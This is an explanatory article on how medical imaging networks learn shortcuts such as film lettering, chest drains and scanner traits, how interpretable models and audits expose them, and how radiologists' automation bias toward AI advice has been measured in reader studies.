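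The heatmaps suggested which features to edit, and editing them one at a time proved that they affected the network's score. When the researchers swapped only the letters between a COVID-19-positive film and a negative one, the negative film's raw score rose from −13.86 to −0.01, increasing the predicted chance of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about even. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. In another negative film, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 films, raised the raw score from −11.24 to −4.77, although the predicted chance stayed below 1 per cent.

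Joseph Janizek, one of the investigators, told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that such a network may seem to behave well on a few films and that the problems become clear only over many. Alex DeGrave thought clinical use of these networks was "rare or nonexistent". In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they advised that every participating hospital contribute both positive and negative films, which would break the link between a film's source and its label.

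Researchers can also audit a dataset before training a diagnostic network on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each respond to a single property, such as sharpness, to check whether that property alone separated positive from negative films. Sharpness and contrast did so in COVIDx, a widely used public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. A dataset that passes such an audit may still contain shortcuts based on properties that were not tested.

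### Recorded race

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White), which radiologists cannot see in the images. On chest radiographs from other hospitals, the networks achieved an AUROC of at least 0.91. Results were similar for hand and neck radiographs within a single collection.

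The group then tried to find the cue by elimination. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, the diagnoses no more than 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together 0.65. When the group clipped the brightest pixels, removing much of the information about bone density, the networks' AUROC stayed at 0.94 or higher. The networks still did well on films filtered so heavily that the radiologists in the group could not tell they were X-rays. In most cases they did nearly as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. However, training on data with an equal distribution of diseases gave an AUROC of only 0.75, so disease patterns may have contributed more than the score for diagnoses alone suggests.

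Heatmaps did not help because the information was nearly everywhere in the image. No region stood out consistently, and when the researchers covered the regions that the maps marked, the AUROC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above.

Unlike a pneumonia network, these networks were trained to recognize race. Gichoya and colleagues connect their result to earlier findings that chest X-ray networks more often wrongly classed Black patients as healthy, but they did not test whether those networks had used race. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) stresses that finding a patient's group or scanner in a network's internal numbers does not show that its diagnoses depend on that information. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) gives a reason for caution, since the site of a brain MRI scan could be identified even from an untrained network. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis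 Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) therefore measures how easily the scanner can be identified separately from how well the network works on a new scanner.

### Audits of large pretrained models

Many developers now adapt one large pretrained model to several tasks, and *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) warns that a shortcut in the original model can spread to all of those tasks. Training on more medical images does not always solve the problem. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure in Brain MRI* (2026) describes a test of 15 pretrained models on twelve unfamiliar mammography collections. Pretraining on mammograms did not guarantee robustness, and a general-purpose model remained competitive.

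Audits often check whether networks rely on chest drains to detect pneumothorax. Doctors insert these tubes to treat the condition, so a network that relies on them does worst on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. An older convolutional network had an AUROC of 0.940 on films with drains and 0.770 on films without. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, found that five of six models pretrained on radiographs and their reports also did better on films with drains. The sixth detected pneumothorax no better than chance on another collection, so its performance had little room to drop. Patients with drains may also have had larger, more obvious pneumothoraces, which would produce a gap even if the networks ignored the drains.

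Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined one of those models in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They trained simple classifiers on MedCLIP's internal features and found a much smaller gap in AUROC, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This does not rule out reliance on drains, because the researchers also divided the films without pneumothorax by drain status. If each AUROC compares only films within one group, a classifier that detected only drains would score 0.5 in both and show no gap. The drain labels were also unreliable. Three of five films that they inspected showed a drain despite a "no drain" label.

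*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses training films in which 75 per cent of pneumothorax cases have a chest drain and 75 per cent of the other cases do not. In its test films, drains are equally common in both groups. A rule based only on drains would be right on 75 per cent of the training films and 50 per cent of the test films.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) edited images more ambitiously than the COVID-19 audit, using a generative model to add one disease to normal chest films and recording how the scores for other diseases changed. Those scores changed in every model tested. Adding a lung mass raised the scores for every finding by 20 to 58 percentile points even in Ark+, the large pretrained model least prone to this.

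Some of those reactions may have been correct, because the software often enlarged the heart when it was meant to add a different disease. Radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92 per cent of the images meant to show added edema, and in 35 to 50 per cent of the images for each of the other diseases. An enlarged heart does not easily explain why added edema changed the score for hernia. Training a network on edited films as well as real ones largely removed the unwanted reactions, but the network then tended to score a disease too low when another was present. This could be a serious fault in a hospital, where patients often have several diseases.

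Other auditors look inside the model. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined a transformer trained on ordinary photographs. In 123 of 200 chest films, they found that one component concentrated on the top left corner, where hospitals print text. When software painted over the text, the component's attention to the lungs rose by about half in those films and stayed the same in the rest.

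Muhumuza and Kalenzi then disabled the component in a version trained to diagnose chest films. The diagnosis changed in 4.9 per cent of the films with the corner effect and 5.2 per cent of the others. Disabling two more components also changed no more diagnoses in the affected films than in the others. They conclude that other parts of the model carry the same information. The simpler explanation is that the diagnoses did not depend on the text. Comparing diagnoses before and after erasing the text would test this more directly.

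A network's features have no names. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) addresses this by breaking the internal numbers of a pneumothorax classifier into simpler features and showing a language model the five films on which each feature is strongest. The language model rates each feature from 0 (evidence of pneumothorax) to 10 (a spurious cue such as a tube or an image border). This makes it practical to screen many features, but a high rating only marks a cue the classifier could use. An editing test is still needed to show that the classifier does use it.

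### Could the cue be real biology?

A cue that means nothing to radiologists may still be a real sign of disease, because networks sometimes find biology that doctors do not routinely look for. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), networks predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, and the predictions held up at other institutions, as expected from known differences in the heart. Predictions of race were less accurate, transferred poorly and seemed to rely on other characteristics that differed between the groups. Gichoya's predictions of race from chest films did transfer, and their source remains unexplained.

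However, good performance at a new hospital is weak evidence that a network is detecting the disease itself. Zech and colleagues point out that networks relying on drains or portable scanners might generalize well, because hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains and use portable scanners for very sick patients. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals, so an external test can miss shortcuts based on either.

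Imaging the same body or specimen on different equipment gives better evidence of whether a model relies on the scanner. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes an experiment in which researchers digitized the same tissue slides on different scanners and trained a model to represent images of the same slide alike. Its AUROC for predicting a cancer mutation rose from 0.738 to 0.768 while the variation between scanners fell by about two thirds, so the useful signal had evidently not come from the scanner. Repeat radiographs would expose patients to extra radiation, but volunteers can have an MRI on two machines.

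The reverse test varies the disease while keeping the equipment and the ward the same. If an unfamiliar cue still separated ill patients from well ones, as confirmed by a later CT or laboratory test, the cue would more likely be biological. Finding the cue before diagnosis or treatment would also favor a biological sign over something like a drain, which appears only once treatment has begun.

A biological cue may still add nothing to what the radiologist knows. DeGrave gave the Allen School the example of a network that infers a higher chance of COVID-19 because it classifies the patient as elderly. The inference is "not wrong per se", but the radiologist already knows the patient's age. Removing every suspect cue would also be a mistake. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* notes that scanner and hospital can also be related to disease severity and lesion visibility,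 so removing all trace of them may remove part of the real signal.

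## Alternatives to heatmaps

DeGrave and colleagues needed heatmaps, generated images and hand-edited films to show that their COVID-19 networks relied on the lettering on the films. A radiologist with one flagged film cannot run all these tests. Some researchers have therefore built networks that identify features a radiologist can name, such as the margin of a mass, and use them to calculate a score. Others leave the network unchanged and look for something more useful than a heatmap to show beside its score.

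### Matching a mass to learned examples

Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, built a network that classifies breast masses on mammograms by comparing them with examples. Cynthia Rudin, a co-author, opposes explaining opaque models after the fact. Ordinary filters first turn the region around the mass into a 14-by-14 grid with 512 numbers in each cell. The network stores eleven prototypes, each a list of 512 numbers copied from one cell of a training image's grid, so the software can display the patch it came from. Four prototypes show circumscribed (sharply outlined) margins, three show indistinct margins, and four show spiculated margins, which have spikes radiating from the edge.

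For a prototype $p$ and a cell $f_l$, the network computes a distance and turns it into a similarity:

$$d_l=\lVert p-f_l\rVert^2,\qquad s_l=\log\frac{d_l+1}{d_l+\epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The network averages the nine highest of the 196 similarities to get one number per prototype, and weighted sums of these give a score for each margin type: $c$ for circumscribed, $i$ for indistinct and $s$ for spiculated. The chance of cancer depends only on those three scores:

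$$y=-16c-10i+6s,\qquad P(\text{cancer})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(y-155)/100}}.$$

This formula is short enough for a radiologist to question its individual terms. Radiologists regard an indistinct margin as suspicious, and the formula scores it as more worrying than a circumscribed one, despite the −10. Evidence for one margin type usually counts against the others, and moving one point from circumscribed to indistinct raises $y$ by 16 − 10 = 6.

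The labelling was demanding because a breast radiologist had to label the margin of every mass, and on 30 images a radiologist also marked the parts of the margin that mattered. Training then penalized prototypes that responded outside the marked areas. An earlier version without these markings was accurate on validation images but used irrelevant parts of the picture, so a prototype network can learn shortcuts too.

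On 78 test images, the network's AUROC for margin type was 0.951, compared with 0.947 for an opaque network with similar filters. For cancer it was 0.84 compared with 0.87, a difference too small to mean much with 75 cases. Barnett and colleagues also left out 620 of their 1,136 masses, nearly all because other tissue obscured the margin, so the network has no category for more than half of the masses.

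A match between two patches does not show what they have in common. The network compares them using 512 unnamed numbers, and a patch with spicules in dense tissue might match because of the spicules, the density or the brightness. Of the pixels where the prototypes responded most strongly, 94 per cent lay within the lesion but only 41 per cent lay on the part of the margin that the radiologist had marked. *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024) allows prototypes of different sizes to capture finer detail. Prototype networks remain a research method, and Barnett's group left testing with readers to future work.

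### Scoring named signs first

A concept bottleneck model scores a set of named signs and then computes the diagnosis from those scores. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) gives the example of a radiologist using such a model to grade knee arthritis. A radiologist who disagrees about a sign can change its score and see how that affects the grade.

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, built one that scores eleven findings and works back from them to six labels, including pneumonia. It assumes that each disease present has its own chance of producing a sign:

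$$P(\text{sign}\mid\text{diseases})=1-(1-\lambda)\prod_{j}(1-\eta_j).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the chance that the sign appears without any of the diseases, and $\eta_j$ is the strength of the link from disease $j$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\lambda$ is 0.05 for consolidation and $\eta_j$ is 0.5 for pneumonia. Consolidation then appears in 52.5 per cent of patients with pneumonia and 5 per cent of the others. If the chance of pneumonia was 20 per cent beforehand, consolidation raises it to 72 per cent, and its absence lowers it to 11 per cent. A radiologist who thinks that the network mistook a vessel for consolidation can switch the sign off and see the new probability.

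One radiologist decided which links the model could use. When Rafferty and colleagues removed that restriction, the model learned a fairly strong link from pneumothorax to an "unremarkable" film.

The restricted model's average AUROC was 0.797, compared with 0.683 for an opaque network of the same basic design. This is weak evidence that naming signs improves accuracy, because the opaque network's figure is low for chest radiographs and neither model was tested at another hospital. The labels for signs and diseases also came from phrase searches of the same written reports, which made them easy to produce but partly circular. Two of the "signs" of pneumonia are infection and pneumonitis, and a radiologist who doubts the diagnosis gains little from a high score for infection. The restricted model recognized consolidation, which a radiologist could check, less well than any other sign, with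 an AUROC of 0.725.

In *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound*, Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues (2024) obtained better labels by having a radiologist outline the lesions and describe five properties of each in the terms of BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for breast imaging. The final dataset had 8,854 images from 994 women. The network did poorly on one property, the change in the image behind the lesion, with an AUROC of 0.616. A second radiologist's agreement with the first on it was only fair, so this property is a weak basis for disputing a result.

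### Correcting a sign

Bunnell and colleagues tested what happens when someone corrects the signs the network got wrong. They raised the score for the right answer to either 51 or 99 per cent.

| Cancer score computed from | AUROC, no correction | Corrected to 51% | Corrected to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five signs, weighted sum | 0.863 | 0.885 | 0.839 |
| Five signs, more complex formula | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.823 |
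| Five signs and one unnamed number | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.851 |

A radiologist who is sure about a margin would naturally enter a value close to certainty, but such values made the cancer scores worse in every version. According to Bunnell's group, this is probably because the last stage was trained on the network's less certain scores. The version with an unnamed extra number was the most accurate before correction, but the small corrections had no effect on its AUROC, which suggests that its cancer scores depended little on the named signs.

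Developers can train a model so that corrections do less harm, but the model may then respond less to all corrections, including helpful ones. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, separate the two effects:

$$\text{error after}=\text{error before}+\text{harm}-\text{gain}.$$

Two models might both start with an average error of 0.50. Correcting the first adds 0.01 of error (the harm) and removes 0.06 (the gain), so it ends at 0.45. Correcting the second adds 0.03 and removes 0.13, so it ends at 0.40. The second is the better model to correct, even though its harm is three times as large. Lai and colleagues compared training for the average correction with training for the worst one on three breast ultrasound collections. Starting from the same predictions, worst-case training reduced the harm, but it reduced the gain by more in all 21 comparisons.

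### When a named sign carries something else

If the score for "irregular margin" tends to be 0.81 on one scanner and 0.84 on another, the screen shows "irregular" in both cases, but the last stage of the network can use the difference to identify the scanner. Researchers call this leakage, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes it as the most fundamental drawback of models trained on labelled signs. Leakage is especially likely when the named signs leave out something important. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained only on local biopsies, which might encode information about metastases in its scores for other features.

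Leakage does not lower accuracy, so, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out, it can be hard to detect. One measure, which *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses, compares how much the predicted score $\hat c$ and the true label $c$ each reveal about the diagnosis $y$:

$$\text{leakage}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c;y)-I(c;y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

$H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the diagnosis, and $I$ is how much knowing the sign reduces it. If the true margin labels remove 30 per cent of the uncertainty about cancer and the network's margin scores remove 42 per cent, the leakage is 0.12. Some of that leakage may be harmless, because a yes-or-no label doesn't record how irregular the margin is, and a score that does would count as leaking.

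*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a more direct test on everyday photographs, shuffling the sign labels among the training images so that they no longer describe the pictures, then retraining the model. A model that relies only on the meaning of its signs should then do no better than guessing. One established design did much better, because its last stage could predict the class from the exact values of the sign scores.

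Some products name signs in a limited way. Samsung's S-Detect software for breast ultrasound lists BI-RADS descriptors beside its assessment of a lesion. But a list of descriptors explains an assessment only if the software computes the assessment from them. If it computes the two separately, changing a descriptor does not change the assessment.

### Reducing a risk network to left-right differences

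Mirai is an opaque network that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years from four mammogram views, two of each breast. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, found a clue to how it works by replacing the images of one breast with mirror images of the other. Mirai then always estimated a low risk, even when the images showed a lesion that needed attention.

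They built a simpler network around that clue. AsymMirai keeps Mirai's filters but discards the transformer that combines their output. For each of the two kinds of view, it measures how much the left and right features differ at each location and takes the window $w$ with the largest difference $D$:

$$\text{risk score}=\tfrac12\left(\max_w D_{1}(w)+\max_w D_{2}(w)\right).$$

A red box marks the window on the mammogram. Choosing this window is a step in the model's calculation, whereas a Grad-CAM map is computed afterwards. The only labels the model needs for training are later cancer diagnoses.

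A radiologist could see from the boxes why AsymMirai's score was too high for three women who stayed free of cancer: one had an implant missing from one view, one had a badly positioned breast, and one had benign calcium deposits. Mirai correctly gave the woman with the implants a low risk. Like AsymMirai, it rated the other two as high risk, but with nothing to show why. However, a box doesn't show what the difference inside it is, because AsymMirai compares unnamed feature maps.

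Donnelly and colleagues call the difference between the left and right breasts a key to Mirai's reasoning. AsymMirai's simple score had a correlation of about 0.7 with Mirai's, so it accounts for roughly half of the variation in Mirai's score. Both networks were less accurate for African American women than for white women; AsymMirai's three-year AUROC was 0.63 for African American women and 0.73 for white women. *Mammo-FM* (2025) rebuilds AsymMirai's design on newer filters and trains it partly to imitate Mirai's five-year risk scores, which could also pass on Mirai's mistakes.

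### What interpretability costs in accuracy

London expects interpretable models to be less accurate, while Mattioli and Pelillo cite work in which they were not. The four comparisons above give some idea of how much accuracy such models lose in radiology.

| Model | Task | AUROC, interpretable | AUROC, opaque | Extra labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | Cancer in a breast mass | 0.84 | 0.87 | Margin type for every mass, drawings on 30 images |
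| Bunnell and colleagues | Cancer on breast ultrasound | 0.865 | 0.850 | Five signs for every lesion |
| Rafferty and colleagues | Six chest labels | 0.797 | 0.683 | Phrase lists applied to existing reports |
| Donnelly and colleagues | Breast cancer within five years | 0.66 | 0.71 | None |

Only AsymMirai shows a clear loss. Its study was also the largest, with 5,419 women in the five-year comparison, and may understate the loss because AsymMirai had been trained on data from other women in the same collection and Mirai had not. The smaller studies could easily have missed a loss of 0.05. For Barnett's network, the confidence interval for cancer runs from 0.74 to 0.94. Bunnell's result depends on which lesions are included, since the opaque network scored higher (0.876 versus 0.862) when the comparison included only lesions that the software had outlined more exactly.

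Some of an opaque network's advantage in accuracy over an interpretable one may come from shortcuts. Barnett's group suggests that the opaque network could have inferred a woman's age from the density of her breast tissue. If so, its lead might shrink at another hospital, but none of the four studies compared the two kinds of model at a hospital new to both.

### Images altered until the result changes

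Mattioli and Pelillo want clinicians to be able to ask whether a flag would have appeared if the image had been different. A counterfactual image is an attempt at an answer. Software looks for an altered scan $x'$ that stays close to the original $x$ but gets the opposite result:

$$\min_{x'}\ \text{error}\big(f(x'),\text{opposite label}\big)+\mu\,\lVert x'-x\rVert,$$

where $f$ is the network and $\mu$ sets the price of each change. Solved pixel by pixel, this usually produces faint noise that reverses the result but that nobody can see. Covering parts of the image with preset values does no better, because, as *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) objects, the result is implausible as a scan. Most methods therefore use a generative model that has learned what scans look like.

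GANterfactual (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) trains one generator to turn healthy chest films into pneumonia films and another to do the reverse. The new film must look real and get the opposite label from the network, and passing it through the other generator must restore the original. *CheXplaining in Style* (2022) uses a different kind of generator and adjusts the visual features it controls. Radiologists then judged whether the changes made clinical sense.

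A third method, Latent Shift, compresses the film into a short code $z$ and moves the code in the direction that changes the score fastest:

$$x'_t=D\!\left(z+t\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z}\right).$$

The decoder $D$ turns a code back into an image, and varying $t$ produces a short animation in which the suspected disease grows or fades. Newer methods use diffusion models, which add noise to the scan and then remove it in small steps, using the network's gradient at each step to push the image toward the opposite label.

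These methods leave the network unchanged, so they don't reduce its accuracy, and they need few labels beyond those used in training. Their weakness is that the generator may change things that the network ignores. In the RoentMod audit, the software often enlarged the heart when it was supposed to add another disease, and in DeGrave's generated films the lungs and the lettering changed together.

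Even a perfect counterfactual may not reveal a false positive. If the network mistook a vessel for consolidation, the altered film will have a fainter shadow there, as it would if the consolidation were real. The results of *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) are consistent with this. Two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 predictions, with ordinary heatmaps and with Latent Shift animations. The animations raised their confidence in true positives but did not significantly change their confidence in false positives.

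### Similar past cases

Software can also support a flag by showing earlier patients whose scans resemble the new one. It takes the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final step, 1,024 of them in CheXNet, and looks for the most similar lists in an archive. A common measure for two lists $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

Retrieval does not change the network's accuracy, and it needs an archive with reliable diagnoses. With those, it can show roughly how often the tool is wrong about films like this one, which was the figure missing from the pneumonia example. If 6 of the 20 most similar flagged films turned out to show pneumonia, a first estimate of the chance that the new film shows it is 30 per cent. With only 20 cases, though, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 12 and 54 per cent.

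The retrieved films may also be similar for reasons unrelated to disease. A network that relies on a marker will retrieve films with the same marker, and the radiologist will see a row of pneumonia cases from one hospital. Retrieval is available commercially, for example in software from the Austrian company contextflow that finds lung CT scans with similar patterns.

### Splitting a network's activity into features

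A sparse autoencoder tries to give names to the numbers inside a finished network. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, applied it to two large pretrained models, using 909,873 CT and MRI slices. One of the models, BiomedParse, describes each slice with 1,536 numbers, most of which respond to a mixture of things. The autoencoder rewrites the list $x$ as a much longer list $h$ of up to 8,192 features, nearly all of them zero for any one slice, and then tries to recover the original:

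$$h=S(Wx),\qquad \hat x=W^{\top}h,\qquad \text{minimize }\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2.$$

The function $S$ keeps only the largest values, so few features can be active at once. As a result, each feature tends to respond to one thing, such as a particular organ in a particular plane.

The training needs no labels. To name a feature, Wesp and colleagues showed a language model the images that activated the feature most strongly and asked for a description. No radiologist checked the names, but a separate run of the same language model tried to pick each description out of five. It succeeded for 70 of the 100 most coherent BiomedParse features and for 83 of 100 in the other model, DINOv3, which had no special medical training.

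With only ten features, BiomedParse's AUROC on tasks such as recognizing which organs are present fell from 0.907 to about 0.80. This is 87.8 per cent of the original score, but guessing would keep 55 per cent. The ten features therefore preserved roughly three quarters of the advantage over guessing.

A sparse autoencoder could also reproduce the output of an untrained network with random weights quite well, although that output was of little use for recognizing anatomy. Accurate reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the features are meaningful. The scans showed only normal anatomy, so the study did not test whether an autoencoder would learn a feature for early pneumonia. Sparse autoencoders are a research tool for now, and seem more useful to auditors than to radiologists reading films.

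### Confidence instead of reasons

An uncertainty estimate indicates when to doubt a result, but not why. Many products already show one as a percentage. Its usefulness depends on calibration, meaning that about 70 per cent of films scored 70 per cent should come from patients with the disease. The scores from Rafferty's concept model were off by less than 1 percentage point on average, and those from the opaque network by almost 4. Both were tested on films from the collection used for training, and calibration often fails where the disease is rarer or more common than in the training data.

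A single percentage mixes two kinds of doubt, one from ambiguity in the film and one from gaps in the training data. Developers can separate them by training several networks from different random starts and comparing their scores. If five networks score one film at 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62, and another at 0.10, 0.20, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, both films average 0.60. The first film is probably ambiguous, while the second may be unlike anything in the training data. Using five networks takes five times as much computing but needs no extra labels. However, if all five learned the same shortcut, they will give similar wrong scores.

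Conformal prediction replaces the percentage with a list of possible answers and a guarantee about how often the list includes the correct one. A hospital takes, for example, 99 of its own films with known diagnoses and records how far the network's score for the correct answer fell below 1. It then takes the 90th smallest shortfall. If that is 0.7, the software will list every answer that scores at least 0.3 on a new film. A film with a pneumonia score of 0.85 gets "pneumonia", and a film with 0.60 gets "pneumonia or no pneumonia", because "no pneumonia" scores 0.40. If new patients resemble the 99, the list will contain the correct answer at least 90 per cent of the time.

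AsymMirai offers a different sign of reliability, which is whether its box stays in place from one year's mammogram to the next. Among 183 women in whom it hardly moved, the three-year AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.68 overall. That group was small and had few cancers, so the 0.92 needs confirmation. Donnelly and colleagues also tried using the steadiness of Mirai's risk scores this way, but it did not reliably help.

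In Chapagai's tests across hospitals, a network's confidence was only a modest guide to which of its flags were wrong. The guarantee in conformal prediction holds only on average across all patients. If a tenth of films look suspicious to a radiologist, the software could be right for only half of those and 95 per cent of the rest, and still reach 90 per cent overall. A hospital could set a separate threshold for the suspicious films, provided that its radiologists record their impressions before they see the network's output.

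## Experiments with radiologists and AI advice

A radiologist using an AI tool can err by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice. Automation bias makes the first error more likely. To measure this bias, researchers show radiologists wrong advice and count how often they follow it.

Counting how often readers accept a tool's advice is not enough to judge an explanation, because readers who trust the tool more will accept more of its advice, whether right or wrong. Reliance is warranted when readers accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, so the relevant measure is the gap between the two acceptance rates. Suppose a heatmap raises acceptance of correct flags from 80 to 90 per cent and of wrong flags from 40 to 50 per cent. The gap stays at 40 points, so readers trust the tool more but are no better at telling correct flags from wrong ones. If the rates had moved to 85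 and 30 per cent instead, the gap would have widened to 55 points, and the heatmap would have helped readers tell the two apart.

### Wrong advice in mammography

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which describes how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

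| Readers | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop of 60 points among inexperienced readers is not the harm done by wrong advice alone. It compares wrong suggestions with correct ones, so it also includes whatever help the correct ones gave. The effect of a tool on overall accuracy depends on the share of its advice that is wrong, $e$:

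$$\text{accuracy}=(1-e)\,a_{\text{correct}}+e\,a_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $a_{\text{correct}}$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ are the readers' accuracy with correct and with wrong advice. For inexperienced readers, the result is 62 per cent if 30 per cent of the advice is wrong and 77 per cent if 5 per cent is. A radiologist who would be right 70 per cent of the time alone would therefore do worse with one of these tools and better with the other. The calculation assumes that the tool's errors do not fall on harder mammograms, and that readers check just as carefully when errors are rare. Neither is certain.

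The display included a heatmap, which gave the radiologists an explanation of sorts, according to captions in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023). They evidently still followed wrong suggestions, though the experiment did not test whether they would have followed more of them without the heatmap.

A commercial product had a similar effect in a study from the University of Nottingham. For *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme as they read 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with it. The tool marked any region to which it gave a suspicion score of 10 or more out of 100. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool had missed and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it had marked. On the missed cancers, the readers' median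 sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without the tool to 39 per cent with it.

The wrong advice in those 14 cases was an absence of marks, so there was no flag for a heatmap to explain.

Eye tracking only partly explains the drop in sensitivity. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with the tool, compared with 0.47 without it. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), the radiologist Filippo Pesapane argues that readers missed cancers because they searched less when the screen was reassuring. But a fall of about 6 per cent seems too small to explain why sensitivity nearly halved. Some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

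Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that visual search changed only when the tool's suggestion was false. This is puzzling if the tool's display caused the change, because the tool shows no mark both when it misses a cancer and when it correctly leaves a healthy breast unmarked. However, the test set had only six unmarked healthy cases, so the study could easily have missed a change in those cases.

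The tool helped readers on the 14 false alarms, raising their specificity from 21 to 39 per cent, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026). In one healthy woman, the tool had marked three regions with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on her mammogram without AI, but only two did so with it. The low scores may have reassured them despite the marks.

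The 21 per cent figure also means that the readers, working alone, were wrong about most of the healthy women whose mammograms the tool had misread. These mammograms seem to be a real instance of the shared errors that made a flag so much less informative in the pneumonia example. The set is too small and too carefully chosen to show how common such errors are.

In another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), 12 screening radiologists from ten institutions detected cancer better with an approved tool than without it. This is consistent with the Nottingham result, which covers only the cancers that the tool missed. Overall performance also includes the cancers that the tool found, and a good tool finds many more than it misses.

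### Marked regions and example images

A group led from Johns Hopkins University compared two kinds of explanation in 2022. It recruited 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, all from the US. Three quarters of the 220 were residents. Each physician diagnosed eight chest radiographs online, with a short history for each patient and advice from a fictional tool called ChestAId. The advice was correct for six radiographs and wrong for two, chosen at random, and always came with a confidence figure between 65 and 94 per cent.

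Each physician was randomly assigned one of two kinds of explanation for the tool's advice. Some saw boxes on the radiograph marking the regions that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw the radiograph beside a typical example of the suggested disease, with a note that the tool had found the two images similar. After viewing the advice, physicians could accept, edit or discard it.

| | Marked regions | Example images |
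|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy, correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy, wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The difference was statistically significant only when the advice was correct. But just 429 readings came with wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect in those cases.

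Even if both differences are real, the formula above gives a higher overall accuracy for marked regions (75.5 per cent) than for example images (70.5 per cent) when a quarter of the advice is wrong. Example images would give higher accuracy only if more than three quarters of the advice were wrong.

The advantage varied by case. On a radiograph with a broken rib, 64 per cent of physicians who saw a box marking the break gave the correct diagnosis, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw an example. On one with air around the right lung, 97 per cent of each group were correct. A box presumably helps most when the abnormality is easy to overlook, although eight radiographs are too few to establish that.

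The group also measured "simple trust", or how quickly a physician's diagnosis moved toward the advice or away from it. Marked regions increased simple trust whether the advice was correct or wrong. Physicians seem to have accepted the marked regions faster without checking them any better. The gain in accuracy may therefore have come from trust, which helps as long as most of the advice is correct.

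The physicians did not notice these effects. The type of explanation did not significantly affect how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their own diagnoses. A hospital that asks its radiologists which display they find helpful could thus miss a seven-point difference in accuracy.

When the advice was correct, radiologists did better with boxes than with examples only if the tool's stated confidence was low, while the other physicians did so only if it was high. The researchers suggest that radiologists distrusted unconvincing examples, while non-radiologists were swayed by a confident tool with a precise box. But the researchers had also made the boxes looser and the examples subtler at low confidence, so the stated confidence itself may not have caused the difference.

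The experiment provides limited evidence about real heatmaps because experienced radiologists drew the boxes to imitate a very good tool, whereas the peak of a Grad-CAM map often misses the disease altogether. Every physician also received some explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether boxes or examples are better than advice alone.

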